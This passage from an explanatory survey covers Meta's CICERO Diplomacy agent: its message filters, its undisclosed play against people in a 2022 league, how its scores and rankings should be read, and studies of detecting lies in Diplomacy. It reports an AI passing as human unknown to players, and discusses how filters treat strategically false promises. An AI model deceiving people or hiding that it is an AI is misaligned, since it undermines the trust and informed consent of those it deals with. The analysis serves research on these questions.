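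In league games with five-minute turns, CICERO took 10 to 30 seconds to generate a message. The team ran each of its six conversations on a separate machine and used another to update its orders. A new message from Italy would interrupt an unfinished reply to Italy, but a message from France would not. If messages from every player had interrupted it, CICERO might never have finished a reply in a busy turn. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that its messages could therefore be slightly out of date with respect to its other conversations. For example, a reply to Italy could presumably go out just after a message from France had changed the plan it was based on.

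### How experts rated the messages

Two expert players who co-wrote the paper rated unfiltered messages from three versions of the dialogue model in 126 situations from human games. They knew that a model had written every message but not which version. They judged whether each message was consistent with the board, whether it was consistent with the agent's plan, and whether it was notably better than an average person's.

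| Information given to the model | Consistent with board | Consistent with plan | High quality | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 62% | 76% | 21% | 8.02 |
| Conversation and board | 84% | 83% | 29% | 7.94 |
| Conversation, board and intent (CICERO) | 87% | 93% | 37% | 7.70 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the messages that people actually wrote, so lower is better.

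Each kind of information mainly improved the measure most related to it. Adding the board raised consistency with the board by 22 points, and adding intents raised it by only another three, which could easily be chance. But intents cut the number of messages that conflicted with the plan from 21 to 9. The number of high-quality messages also rose, from 37 to 47, but this gain is less certain because there were so few situations.

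Even with no information about the plan or the board, the model wrote messages that fit the plan 76% of the time. Many Diplomacy messages don't commit the sender to any move, so they are unlikely to conflict with the plan. The experts chose the situations because they were interesting, so the percentages would probably be different in an ordinary game.

Intents did not improve CICERO's scores in simulated games. Against six imitation agents, CICERO scored 32.0% and a version without intents or filters scored 35.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Against six copies of CICERO, that version scored 14.5%, almost exactly an even share among seven players.

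According to the authors, the imitation agents responded to how many messages they received and hardly at all to what the messages said. People who exchange many friendly messages tend to cooperate, and the agents had learned this link but not to check the content. Filtering reduced the number of messages, so removing it could only help against such opponents. This explanation is plausible, and it makes these games a poor test of whether intents work.

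The team never ran games between people and a model without intents, which would have been a better test. MetaAI_Official explained on Reddit that such a model would probably have frustrated people, who would then have been unlikely to cooperate with it and would quickly have recognized it as an AI. The expert ratings are good evidence that intents made messages more accurate, but no one has directly measured how much intents contributed to CICERO's results against people.

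### Filtering out nonsense

CICERO sent an average of about 130 messages per game, and a single silly one could lose it an ally. The dialogue model also imitated the style of its own earlier messages, so one bad message tended to lead to more. The team therefore passed every candidate message through a series of filters.

The largest filter consisted of 16 classifiers, each trained to distinguish human messages from faulty ones. To produce the faulty messages, the team damaged human ones in ways that resembled the dialogue model's mistakes. For example, they replaced "Paris" with "Picardy", or deleted the last few messages of a conversation so that the reply no longer made sense. They also blanked out half the words in a message and had a weaker model fill the gaps without seeing the board or the conversation, which produced fluent but often incorrect text. Some classifiers specialized in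 numbers, negations or explanations, which the dialogue model often got wrong.

CICERO discarded a message if any of the 16 classifiers scored it as too likely to be nonsense. Experts had labeled 362 messages, 96 of them as nonsense, and Bakhtin and colleagues report that the classifiers could catch 83% of those 96.

The classifiers also discarded many good messages. In the sample of 1,448 messages that the team used to adjust the filter, 24% were nonsense. The final settings caught 90% of the nonsense but rejected 63% of all the messages, so roughly 600 of the 915 rejected messages were sensible. In CICERO's games with people, the classifiers rejected 53% of candidate messages.

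Rejecting a good message does little harm if the model can quickly write another. But a strict filter may favor bland replies, since "ok" is almost never wrong. The team checked for this and found that filtering shortened the median message by 7.3%, but by only 1.7% among messages of at least 30 characters. So most of the effect came from very short messages, and filtering affected detailed proposals fairly little.

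Simpler rules caught other problems. CICERO could not repeat a message word for word within a turn, or send very short messages in a row to the same player. One list banned about 100 words and phrases, including "timezone" and "previous game", because the model had learned to chat about a life it did not have. Another list blocked offensive language. In a sample of 1,330 candidate messages, these rules together rejected about 15%, mostly for being too short.

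### Catching messages that contradict the plan

Even with an intent as input, the dialogue model sometimes wrote messages that conflicted with that intent. To catch these, CICERO used a model that predicts orders from the board and the conversation, and calculated the probability of its own planned orders with and without each candidate message. If adding the message lowered the probability by more than a small margin, CICERO discarded the message.

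Suppose CICERO, as Austria, plans to support Italy into Bulgaria, and the model gives that move a probability of 60%. Adding "Sure thing! I have ordered SER to support GRE to BUL" to the conversation would raise that probability, while adding "Sorry, I need Serbia to hold this turn" would lower it sharply. CICERO would therefore not send the second message.

The team tested the check on 1,013 messages from five games that an early version of the agent had played against people. Experts found that 20 messages contradicted the intent. The check caught 13 of them (65%) but also rejected nearly 240 of the other messages (24%), so about one rejection in 19 was a real contradiction. The 65% figure is quite uncertain because it is based on only 20 cases.

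An expert who reviewed five games between copies of the agent agreed that most rejected messages weren't clear contradictions. But the expert thought the filter improved the conversation, because most of the other messages it removed were bad dialogue or "generic waffle". The filter covers only CICERO's own orders for the current turn, so a message could still misstate what CICERO wanted from the other player or planned for next year.

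An agent can run a much more exact check if its offers have a fixed format. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark in which language models negotiate over tariffs and shares, one agent design, like CICERO, keeps its plan separate from its wording. Before the agent signs, a program checks that the terms are valid and consistent with the agent's current intent. CICERO had no formal terms to compare, so it had to estimate what a sentence implied.

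### Catching messages that give too much away

A truthful message can still hurt the player who sends it. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where honestly announcing that you are about to play rock would be foolish. CICERO's last main filter was meant to block such messages by estimating how each one would affect CICERO's expected score.

CICERO wrote eight candidate messages. For each one, it used piKL to predict how the recipient would play after receiving it, then calculated the value of its own planned orders against that prediction. If the best and worst scores were at least 0.007 apart on a scale where a win is 1, or differed by a factor of at least 1.1, it dropped the worst three messages and picked randomly from the other five. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15% of the time. They wanted to avoid blunders without restricting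 the conversation too much, so they did not make CICERO always send the top-scoring message.

Suppose CICERO, still playing Austria, plans to attack the Italian army in Greece. Announcing the attack would help Italy prepare, so the value filter would tend to reject that message. A false promise to support Italy into Bulgaria might score well on that filter, because it could keep Italy from defending. But it would make the attack on Greece look less likely, so the intent check should reject it. Messages that neither reveal nor deny the attack, such as a question about Turkey, are the most likely to pass both filters.

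In 127 test situations, experts compared messages that the value filter had accepted with messages it had rejected. When they had a preference, they chose the accepted message 62% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

It is also unclear how much harm these leaks did. Goff told Vice that as CICERO became more truthful, it became more likely to reveal an attack to its target beforehand, but still performed better. Goff argued that a player who has heard the truth about an attack has more reason to believe a later promise of peace. Goff gave no figures. The planner could not account for this benefit because it ignored a message's effects beyond the current turn.

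### What an intent leaves out

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that intents consisting only of moves gave them limited control over other uses of language, such as asking questions, explaining a decision or choosing when to reveal information. CICERO did all of these, but how it did them depended on the dialogue model.

In one example, England wants both France and Germany to support its army into Belgium. It asks each of them for that support, but in its message to Germany it also suggests that France is going to fall because Italy has turned aggressive. Both requests match the planned moves exactly, but the intent does not specify whether England should predict the collapse of a country whose help it needs on the same turn.

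Some plain contradictions also got past the filters. In a test game against one of the authors, CICERO, playing Austria, asked whether Italy could move its army from Apulia to Venice. Italy said that was the plan. Later CICERO wrote, "I'm not a fan of the move to Venice." Italy pointed out that CICERO had suggested the move.

The intent check was not designed to catch this kind of mistake, because it covered only CICERO's orders and the disputed move was Italy's. CICERO's plan may also have changed between the two messages, in which case each could have matched its plan at the time. The nonsense classifiers used the earlier conversation but still missed the mistake.

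## CICERO in the 2022 online league and how its skill was measured

The team entered CICERO in an online league on webDiplomacy because games against other programs could not measure how well it negotiated with people. CICERO played 40 games against 82 people from August 19 to October 13, 2022. In these "blitz" games, players had five minutes to negotiate each turn and could finish a game within two hours.

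Bakhtin and colleagues report that CICERO sent 5,277 messages over 72 hours of play and exchanged an average of 292 messages per game. Its mean score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five.

CICERO also won an eight-game tournament within the league, which had 21 participants. Each could play up to six games and was ranked by the average of their best three scores. This favored people who played often, because they could drop their worst results, and only six of the 21 played at least five games. The win therefore adds little evidence of skill beyond CICERO's 40-game average, which includes its bad games.

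### What the players knew

Players could not see each other's usernames during a game. webDiplomacy tells its users that it takes part in AI research and that some game modes include AI agents, but nobody told the league's players that they were facing one in these games. The team told them after the research ended, asked for their consent before publishing any of their conversations with CICERO, and offered them a way to contact the authors.

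Brown and colleagues say they chose this secrecy because they wanted to find out whether CICERO could pass as a person and because they expected people to treat a known bot differently. In an earlier no-press experiment, several players had said that they tried to identify the agent in order to attack it. Unlike in chess, players who dislike computers can join forces against one in Diplomacy. If all six opponents agree to attack the bot, they will almost certainly destroy it, however good it is, and its score will then reflect their dislike more than its skill.

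Hidden usernames also made it harder for players to carry grudges from one game to the next, even though many met CICERO repeatedly and two played with it 11 times each. The league therefore measured how well CICERO could build trust within a game, but not whether it could keep a good reputation among people who remembered it from earlier games.

No message sent during the games suggested that anyone thought they were playing with an AI. After one game, a player mentioned in the chat that one of CICERO's accounts might be a bot, but this did not lead others to detect it. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that CICERO's mistakes went unnoticed partly because of time pressure and because people sometimes make similar mistakes. The players also had no particular reason to look for a bot, and nobody asked them to guess. Wongkamjan and colleagues later ran games in which the players had been warned.

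### What a score of 25.8% means

The league used sum-of-squares scoring, and every game stopped at the end of 1908 unless somebody won earlier. If the seven players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centers, the squares add up to 238, so the leader scores 100/238, or 42%. The player with eight centers scores 27%, which is close to CICERO's average. The player with five holds slightly more than a seventh of the centers but scores only 10.5%.

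A player who reaches 18 centers scores 100% and everyone else gets nothing. This makes the 18th center very valuable, since a player with 17 centers, against rivals on 5, 4, 3, 3, 2 and 0, would score 82%.

In both cases, the scores in a game add up to 100%. If CICERO averages 25.8%, the other six players must average 12.4%, a sixth of the remaining 74.2%. The second average therefore follows from the first, whoever the opponents were, and is not a separate result.

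In the best-known description of the result, Meta announced that CICERO had achieved "more than double the average score of the human players". This is true, as CICERO averaged 25.8% and the humans 12.4%, but CICERO's own success lowered the human average. Seven equally skilled players would average 14.3% each, and CICERO scored 1.8 times that. Under this scoring, anyone who averages more than 25% automatically has more than double the average of their opponents.

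### How CICERO ranked among the players

Brown and colleagues list every participant's average score and number of games, so readers can work out the ranking with different cutoffs.

| Participants counted | CICERO's rank | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10th of 83 | top 12% |
| At least two games | 4th of 46 | top 9% |
| At least three games | 3rd of 34 | top 9% |
| At least five games | 2nd of 19 | top 11% |

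Marginal Revolution's *AI Conquers Diplomacy* (2022), a post on an economics blog, put CICERO in the top 10% of players but left out the condition that they had played more than one game. The claim is strictly wrong without that condition, but the condition is sensible. Six of the nine people above CICERO in the full list had played only once. Of the 37 people who played a single game, four scored above 45% and 13 scored zero, so one game is a very poor measure of anyone's skill.

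Averaging over 40 games greatly reduces the effect of luck, but a lot remains. Diplodocus's average over 50 no-press games had a standard error of four points. If CICERO's results varied about as much from game to game, its 40-game average would have a standard error of about 4.5 points. That average was 11.5 points above an equal share, so luck is unlikely to explain CICERO's lead over an average player.

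CICERO's exact rank is less certain. Among people with at least five games, only one scored higher, averaging 35% over 11 games. By the same rough estimate, that average has a standard error of about 8.5 points, so the nine-point gap could easily be chance. However, the comparison slightly favored CICERO, because the list covers only games it played in, so every person faced CICERO in every game while CICERO never had to face itself.

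The draw for countries also adds luck, because some starting positions are better than others. In the simulated tests, Brown and colleagues balanced the draw by having each agent play 40 games as each of the seven countries, 280 in all. A league of 40 games cannot balance it nearly as well.

### The effect of the other players

CICERO's score also depended on which opponents it faced. The 18 people who played at least five games filled 129 of the 240 human seats and averaged 14.4%, while everyone else averaged 10.0%. CICERO would probably have scored less than 25.8% against six of these frequent players, but it is hard to tell how much less.

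The simulated games, in which one agent played against six copies of another, show how large this effect can be.

| Single agent | Score against six imitation agents | Score against six copies of CICERO |
|---|---|---|
| CICERO | 32.0% ± 1.7% | 14.3% |
| CICERO sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% ± 1.9% | 15.7% ± 1.2% |
| CICERO without any dialogue | 10.8% ± 1.1% | 10.5% ± 1.0% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% ± 0.5% |

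The 14.3% scores are exact because all seven players in those games were the same.

Sending more messages raised CICERO's score by 18 points against the imitation agents but made no clear difference against copies of CICERO, so the apparent benefit depended on the opponent. CICERO used the more talkative setting in the league. People are presumably harder to win over with more messages than the imitation agents, but none of these games measured how much the setting helped against them.

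Skill at moving units did not guarantee a good score either. Diplodocus-High, which sends no messages, had come first in the no-press tournament but scored 11.3% against the six imitation agents, less than an equal share.

### Whether the fixed ending helped

Everyone in the league knew the game would end in 1908. Zvi, who writes a newsletter about AI, argued that this helped CICERO. One of CICERO's authors replied in the comments that it had probably hurt the agent, because CICERO handles endgame tactics well and would have gained from playing until, say, 1910. The author also pointed out that Diplodocus had done well in a tournament without a fixed ending.

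Zvi accepted that CICERO might play endgames well but expected most experts to do so too. He worried that a known ending changes how people play the turns before it. This seems right in principle, because a player betrayed on the last turn cannot retaliate, so threats of revenge deter less as 1908 approaches. CICERO's planner ignored the long-term consequences of breaking a promise anyway, but the human players could exploit the deadline too. Neither side had results from full-press games with a different ending, and the no-press tournament is only indirect evidence because its players could not make promises in words.

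They also disagreed about CICERO's strategy. Zvi had judged CICERO "mediocre at tactics and lousy at strategy" from one sample game against six bots. The author, who had placed third in that year's North American championship, answered that experts generally thought the tactics extremely strong and saw more room for improvement in the dialogue. They then argued about one French attack on Belgium. An expert the author consulted thought the attack was good but should not be automatic, and that Zvi's alternative was also reasonable. Zvi added the objections to the original post. Forty scored games are better evidence than one reviewed game, but the scores don't show which part of CICERO's play was strong, because they combine tactics, persuasion and luck.

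### What Elo ratings assume

An average score makes no allowance for the strength of the opponents. Rating systems try to correct for this, and the most common is Elo, which Arpad Elo designed for chess. webDiplomacy uses a slight variant of it. If player i has rating rᵢ and player j has rating rⱼ, the predicted probability that i beats j is

1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

A rating lead of 100 points gives a player a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points gives 91%. After each game, the system adds K × (result − prediction) to the player's rating, where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, the prediction is the player's chance of winning, and K is usually 16 or 32. Players therefore gain more for beating stronger opponents. With K = 32, a player with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points for a win and loses about 20 for a loss.

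The formula assumes that one number can describe each player's skill against everyone. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) points out that this fails for rock-paper-scissors. If one player always chooses rock, another paper and the third scissors, each always beats one rival and always loses to the other. Elo gives all three the same rating, so it predicts that every match is even.

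Ratings can also depend on who else is in the pool. In another example from Lanctot and colleagues, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The researchers then add nearly identical copies of B. With ten copies, most of the results are close matches involving some version of B, and Elo fits those more closely than A's results against C. It now predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time, although neither player has changed. AI researchers often test several versions of the same program together, so they can easily create this situation by accident.

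Elo is also hard to apply to Diplomacy because it compares two players and a game has seven. Lanctot and colleagues order the players by their final number of centers and treat the game as 21 separate matches, one for each pair. Only the order counts, so a player with 12 centers gets the same win over one with 11 as over one with none.

The 21 results are not really separate, either. Suppose France and Germany destroy England while Turkey, on the far side of the board, finishes with four centers. Turkey gets credit for beating England, though the two may never have fought. If players gang up on someone because of their high rating, that person's rating falls as if they had lost six fair matches.

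### Treating each game as a vote

Lanctot and colleagues propose ranking players with voting methods. Each game counts as one voter, and its ballot is the order in which the players finished. Because these methods use only that order, they can combine results from games or tasks with different scoring systems.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which voting and Elo disagree. Three players meet in five games, finishing in the order A, B, C twice and C, A, B three times. C finishes ahead of both A and B in three of the five games, which makes C the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats each rival in a majority of head-to-head comparisons.

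Elo nevertheless ranks A first, because A beats B in all five games and C in two, winning seven of ten comparisons to C's six. Which of them is the better player depends partly on what "better" means. C wins more games but finishes last in the others, while A never finishes below second. C would have the stronger case in a Diplomacy league that rewards outright wins, though A might in one that rewards surviving in a good position.

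The earlier of the two papers tested several voting methods on 31,049 games that 52,958 people played on webDiplomacy between 2008 and 2019. The researchers ranked the players using 28,049 of the games and used the ranking to predict the finishing order in the other 3,000. They repeated this with 50 random splits of the data. The error is the average number of the 21 pairs of players in a game that the ranking put in the wrong order, so guessing would give an error of about 10.5.

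The best method was Copeland's, which gives a player one point for each rival they have beaten more often than they have lost to and half a point for each tie. Approval voting, which counts how often a player finishes in the top two or three, also did significantly better than Elo. But Borda, which gives points for every place, did significantly worse.

The later paper introduced Soft Condorcet Optimization, which looks for the ranking that gets the fewest pairs wrong. It gives each player a rating θ. Whenever a finishes ahead of b, the pair adds a cost of

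1 / (1 + e^((θₐ − θ_b)/τ))

where τ controls how sharply the cost changes. If a has a much higher rating than b, the ranking has the pair in the right order and the cost is close to 0. If b has a much higher rating, the cost is close to 1. The total is therefore a smoothed count of the mistakes, which a computer can reduce by adjusting the ratings a little at a time. Lanctot and colleagues proved that the ratings with the lowest possible total put a Condorcet winner first if there is one, although the step-by-step method is not guaranteed to find those ratings.

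A second version penalizes a ranking according to how many places each player is out of position.

| Ranking method | Pairs in the wrong order, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Plurality (counting first places) | 8.57 |
| Elo | 8.34 |
| Copeland | 8.34 |
| Soft Condorcet, counting wrong pairs | 8.10 |
| Soft Condorcet, counting places | 8.05 |

Copeland no longer had an advantage over Elo in the later test. This may be because the later test, unlike the earlier one, required everyone in the 3,000 games to have appeared in the other games too. If so, Copeland's earlier advantage came largely from how the methods handled people with no record.

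The new method's lead is also slightly overstated, because its error figures are the lowest it reached during training, and picking those points required looking at the test results. The error then rose again, probably from overfitting, as the ratings began to fit chance patterns in the training games.

The version that counts places did best, even though it shares Elo's supposed fault and puts A first in the five-game example. Finding Condorcet winners therefore probably didn't improve the predictions.

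All the differences are small. The best ranking puts about 62% of pairs in the right order, compared with 60% for Elo and 50% for guessing. The average person in the data had played only about four games, and fewer than one in 2,000 possible pairs of players had ever met, so any method has to infer most comparisons from chains of other people's games. Playing more games would probably improve a ranking more than changing the formula.

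## How people lie to each other in Diplomacy and how well lies are detected

Two players with the same rating may have earned it in different ways, one by keeping allies and the other by deceiving them. Researchers have studied how people deceive each other in Diplomacy and whether a program could warn the victim in time, but they have not all counted the same behavior as deceit.

### What counts as a lie

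Suppose again that Austria is talking to Italy, which wants to take Bulgaria with its army in Greece. Austria could mislead Italy in several ways, some without saying anything false.

| What Austria does | Did Austria knowingly say something false? | Do Austria's orders contradict its message? |
|---|---|---|
| Promises support while planning to attack Greece | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a Turkish proposal for a joint attack on Italy | Yes | No |
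| Chats about Turkey and never mentions its planned attack on Greece | No | No |
| Promises support, then decides it needs the army for defense | No | Yes |
| Promises support, then enters the wrong order by mistake | No | Yes |

Asking players to mark their own lies should identify false promises and invented proposals. Comparing messages with orders also identifies false promises, but it includes promises broken because a player changed their mind or made a mistake. Neither method identifies omissions, such as the attack that Austria never mentioned.

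Lies about other players are common enough to matter and hard to check. In an example from *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024), France tells England that Germany wanted France to attack. The commentary on the example describes this as a lie meant to shift the blame for France's own plans onto Germany. England believes France and replies that it suspects "we're being played". England could not have learned from France's orders what Germany had really said.

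Wongkamjan and colleagues used both methods in their 2024 paper on CICERO. They count a commitment as broken whenever a player promises a move and then does not order it. In one of their examples, Germany agrees to move to Sweden but goes to Denmark to defend against France, without telling England. They treat this as deception even if Germany meant what it said, because England may act on the old promise. England suffers the same harm either way, but the broken promise is poor evidence that Germany intended to mislead.

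Their program for finding broken commitments translates each message into a formal notation and compares the result with the orders. In a check of about 4,800 messages, about half of the broken commitments it reported were real, and it found 71% of the real ones. It often misread complicated sentences, and it could not detect a betrayed alliance if the players had never named a move.

The "truthful" subset of CICERO's training data probably also mixed up different kinds of deceit. Meta's team selected it by looking for likely complaints, and a player who loses a supply center because an ally changed their mind may complain as much as one who was lied to.

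### Friendly messages before a betrayal

In *Linguistic Harbingers of Betrayal*, Niculae, Kumar and colleagues (2015) defined betrayal solely by the orders players gave, not by what they intended. They collected 249 games with 145,000 messages from two online platforms, where a season lasted nine days on average. Supporting another player's unit counted as friendly, while invading that player's territory or supporting their enemy counted as hostile.

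Two players counted as friends if they had supported each other at least twice in a row over at least three seasons. If the friendship ended in two or more hostile acts, whoever attacked first counted as the betrayer. In one exchange, Germany offers to support Austria's armies as they move east. Austria answers, "Sounds like a perfect plan! Happy to follow through", then immediately invades Germany.

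A friendship that had lasted two seasons had a 35% chance of ending, compared with 23% for one that had lasted ten or more. A program that seemed to detect betrayal in the players' language might therefore only be detecting how long they had been allies. To prevent this, the researchers paired each betrayal with an unbroken friendship of similar length from a similar stage of the game. They also used only messages sent before the last friendly act, when the victim was still cooperating.

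In the friendships that ended in betrayal, the two players wrote less alike than in the matching friendships that did not. The future betrayer expressed more positive sentiment than players in the matching friendships did. The victim used more words about future plans, such as "next" and "thereafter", than the betrayer. One player also tended to send more messages than the other. The betrayer seemed slightly more polite on average, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.09).

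Some of these signs changed as the attack approached. The betrayer became even more positive but less polite, while the victim became more polite and made more requests. Niculae and colleagues suggest that a partner's plans and requests may put pressure on the friendship. If so, some of these signs may help cause betrayal as well as predict it.

The cues were weak predictors of betrayal. A program used them to classify 1,375 seasons, 663 of them from friendships that ended in betrayal, and was right 57% of the time. Always guessing that the friendship would last would have been right 52% of the time.

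Niculae and colleagues say that the program did better than the victims, who performed at chance level. This comparison can't show how often people see a betrayal coming, because the study's design guarantees that the victims fail. A player who saw an attack coming would probably have stopped helping or struck first, and the case would then have dropped out of the data or counted as that player's own betrayal.

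A warm tone is also normal among players who are doing well. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label eight negotiation tactics in human games from webDiplomacy. All eight, including compliments, reassurance and building rapport, correlated with gaining centers that year. The correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, with the strongest for talk about specific moves. A player who distrusted every warm message would therefore turn away many useful allies.

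### Lies that players marked themselves

For *It Takes Two to Lie* (2020), Denis Peskov, Benny Cheng and colleagues collected 17,289 private messages from 12 games. Senders marked whether each message was a lie, and recipients marked whether they believed it. *UNIDECOR* (2023), which brings together many collections of true and deceptive texts, notes that none of the others it covers record what the recipient thought.

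Players marked 842 of their messages (4.9%) as lies. In one, the player controlling Italy assured another player that "every single message I've sent you all game has been truth".

Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025) sorted these lies by keyword in *Should I Trust You?* They counted 286 as lies about moves because the messages contained words such as "support" or "attack", but 459 contained none of their keywords. The sorting is crude. One player wrote, "Not sure what your plan is", and then claimed to be covering Marseilles, Paris and Belgium. The words "not sure" put this message under "withholding information", although it makes a claim about the sender's own units. Most true omissions can't appear in this collection, because a player who keeps quiet has no message to mark as a lie.

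### Why accuracy is misleading

The players in the 2024 games that Wongkamjan and colleagues ran also marked their lies and suspicions, under a broader definition of lying that included hedging about alliances. Not counting messages to or from CICERO, the players sent 2,276 messages. They marked 45 as lies and suspected 162, but only five messages were in both groups. That leaves 40 lies that were not suspected, 157 suspected messages that were not marked as lies, and 2,074 messages that were neither marked as lies nor suspected.

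| | Recipient suspected a lie | Recipient did not |
|---|---|---|
| Sender marked a lie | 5 | 40 |
| Sender did not mark a lie | 157 | 2,074 |

The recipients judged 2,079 of the 2,276 messages correctly, an accuracy of 91%. A player who believed every message would have had an accuracy of 98% without catching a single lie. When nearly all messages are true, accuracy depends mostly on how rarely recipients doubt the true ones.

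Researchers therefore use two other measures. Precision is the share of suspected messages that really were lies, here 5/162, or 3%. Recall is the share of lies that the recipient suspected, here 5/45, or 11%. A detector can easily do well on one of them alone, since suspecting everything gives a recall of 100%. The F-score combines the two:

F = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An F-score is low whenever precision or recall is low. The recipients' F-score was 4.8%, compared with 3.9% if they had suspected every message. If they had picked the 162 messages they suspected at random, they would have caught about three lies instead of five.

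These players had only ten minutes per turn and knew that some of their opponents were programs, which may have made them less suspicious of each other. The best model from Peskov and colleagues, which used the conversation and the balance of power on the board, predicted lies nearly as well as the human recipients did.

In a second test by Niculae and colleagues, the program was given only friendships that ended in betrayal and had to pick out the last season before the final friendly act. Only 14% of the seasons qualified. The program's F-score was 31%, compared with 25% for flagging every season. Of its false alarms, 39% were near misses, within two seasons of the last friendly act.

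### Checking an offer against the board

All of these methods rely heavily on how people write. An experienced player would also look at the board and ask whether an offer is too good to be true. *Should I Trust You?* presents CTRL-D, a method that makes this check by calculation.

CTRL-D first translates a message into the moves it proposes for the recipient and the moves the sender promises in return. It then uses CICERO's policy to guess what the players might do instead, and CICERO's value function to estimate how each combination of moves would turn out. From these estimates it computes three numbers, where u is a player's expected score:

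bait = u(recipient, if they accept and the sender keeps the promise) − u(recipient, if they follow their own plan and the sender does what it promised)

switch = u(recipient, if they accept and the sender keeps the promise) − u(recipient, if they accept and the sender betrays them)

edge = u(sender, if the recipient accepts and the sender betrays them) − u(sender, if the recipient follows their own plan and the sender makes the same attack)

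"Bait" measures how attractive the offer looks, "switch" measures how much a betrayal would hurt the recipient, and "edge" measures how much the sender would gain from being believed.

Suppose Austria offers to support Italy's army from Greece into Bulgaria but could attack Greece instead. Italy's own plan is to keep the army in Greece with support from a fleet in the Ionian Sea. That would stop the Austrian attack, but the fleet can't help the army hold Greece if the army tries to leave. The values below are invented.

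| Italy | Austria | Value to Italy | Value to Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks Bulgaria | Supports Italy | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| Stays in Greece | Offers support that Italy does not use | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Attacks Bulgaria | Attacks Greece | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| Stays in Greece | Attacks Greece | 0.17 | 0.15 |

The bait is 0.24 − 0.18 = 0.06, the switch is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14, and the edge is 0.22 − 0.15 = 0.07. All three are positive, so the offer fits the pattern of a trap.

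Honest offers can show the same pattern, because most alliances worth joining give each partner a chance to betray the other. CTRL-D therefore uses a small neural network rather than a fixed cutoff. Its inputs are the three numbers and a numerical summary of the message's wording from BERT, an older language model. The network learned from about 1,800 messages in Peskov's collection.

### How well CTRL-D did

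The researchers tested CTRL-D on 1,000 other messages from the same collection, 80 of them lies, and compared it with Peskov's model and Llama 3.1, a language model with 8 billion parameters. Llama received the message, the board and the orders CICERO would expect from the sender if it had read no messages. In one version, Llama judged whether the message was deceptive. In the other, it compared the message with the expected orders, and the message counted as deceptive if at least half of the orders did not match it.

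| Method | Precision | Recall | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% | 38.0% |
| CTRL-D with translations corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% | 45.7% |
| Peskov's model | 26.3% | 17.1% | 20.7% |
| Llama, judging directly | 9.5% | 55.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama, comparing orders | 14.7% | 6.5% | 9.0% |

Llama's direct judgments were close to useless. It called 45.5% of the messages lies, when only about 8% were. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that Llama relied too much on the orders CICERO expected. A player usually has many sensible moves, so choosing one that CICERO didn't expect is weak evidence of lying.

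CTRL-D flagged only 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies. With so few flags, its true precision could plausibly be as low as 75%. The false alarm was an offer from Germany to Russia, which Germany honored even though it could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia. The three numbers can indicate an opportunity to cheat, but not whether the player will take it.

CTRL-D missed 61 lies. In 41 of these, it had found no proposed moves to evaluate, and none of the 41 belonged to the keyword category for lies about moves. When the researchers corrected the translations of the other 20 by hand, CTRL-D caught five more. Better translation would therefore help a little, but most of the missed lies were not about deals over moves.

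The paper's stated goal was high recall, so that a program could make players stop and think about suspicious offers, but it achieved high precision instead. Such a program would rarely flag an honest offer. However, it would miss about three out of four lies, and players might start to assume that any offer without a warning was safe.

The comparison also favors CTRL-D because it was trained on messages in which lies were marked, while Llama had only its instructions. CTRL-D's training and test messages also came from the same 12 games, so it may have learned something about particular players or conversations. Niculae and colleagues avoided this problem by never splitting a game between training and testing. The CTRL-D paper also does not test the same network without bait, switch and edge, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the board.

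A second test used Meta's much larger collection of games, which includes games with CICERO. CTRL-D flagged 1.4% of the messages. Human reviewers agreed with 72.7% of its flags, compared with 28.2% of the flags from the version of Llama that compared orders. This is better evidence that CTRL-D works outside the 12 games, but the reviewers judged deception by comparing promises with final orders, so they could count a change of mind as deception and would miss a lie about another player. Nobody had marked the lies in these games, so the test doesn't measure recall.

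### Detection since then

The most recent detection work on Peskov's collection appears to be *PU-Lie* (2025). During training, it treats messages without a lie label as a mixture of truths and lies. This is sensible because players in the middle of a game may forget to mark a lie or decide that a half-truth doesn't count.

*Looking Into The Past* (2026) studied Avalon, a hidden-role game, and found that the dialogue before a message can help a program judge whether the message is deceptive.

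Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 25 years of attempts to detect lies in text. Across 3,653 models, they estimated an average accuracy of 74.4% on data with equal numbers of truths and lies. On data where 90% of the texts belonged to one class, they estimated 83.6%, which is worse than always guessing that class. Large language models were about as accurate as much simpler statistical methods. But only 12 reports in that comparison used large language models, and some of those models were several generations old, so current ones may do better.

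Accuracy near 75% would be of little use in Diplomacy. Suppose a program correctly judges 75% of lies and 75% of truths, and 4.9% of messages are lies, as in Peskov's games. Out of 1,000 messages, it would catch 37 of the 49 lies but also flag 238 true messages. A player who distrusted an ally whenever the program flagged a message would be wrong about six times out of seven.

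## Twenty-four games between people and CICERO: persuasion, lying and passing as human

CICERO's results in the 2022 league did not show how much its messages had contributed. Meta (2022) had said that CICERO could work out whose support it would need later in a game and "craft a strategy to win that person's favor". Bakhtin and colleagues claimed less in their paper on CICERO, since it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of the current turn. Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) tested how persuasive and honest CICERO was in 24 new games with people.

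### How the games worked

People filled 69 of the 168 seats, two to four in each game, and copies of CICERO filled the other 99. The researchers recruited the players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each turn lasted ten minutes, and games typically ended after 14 turns, or seven game years.

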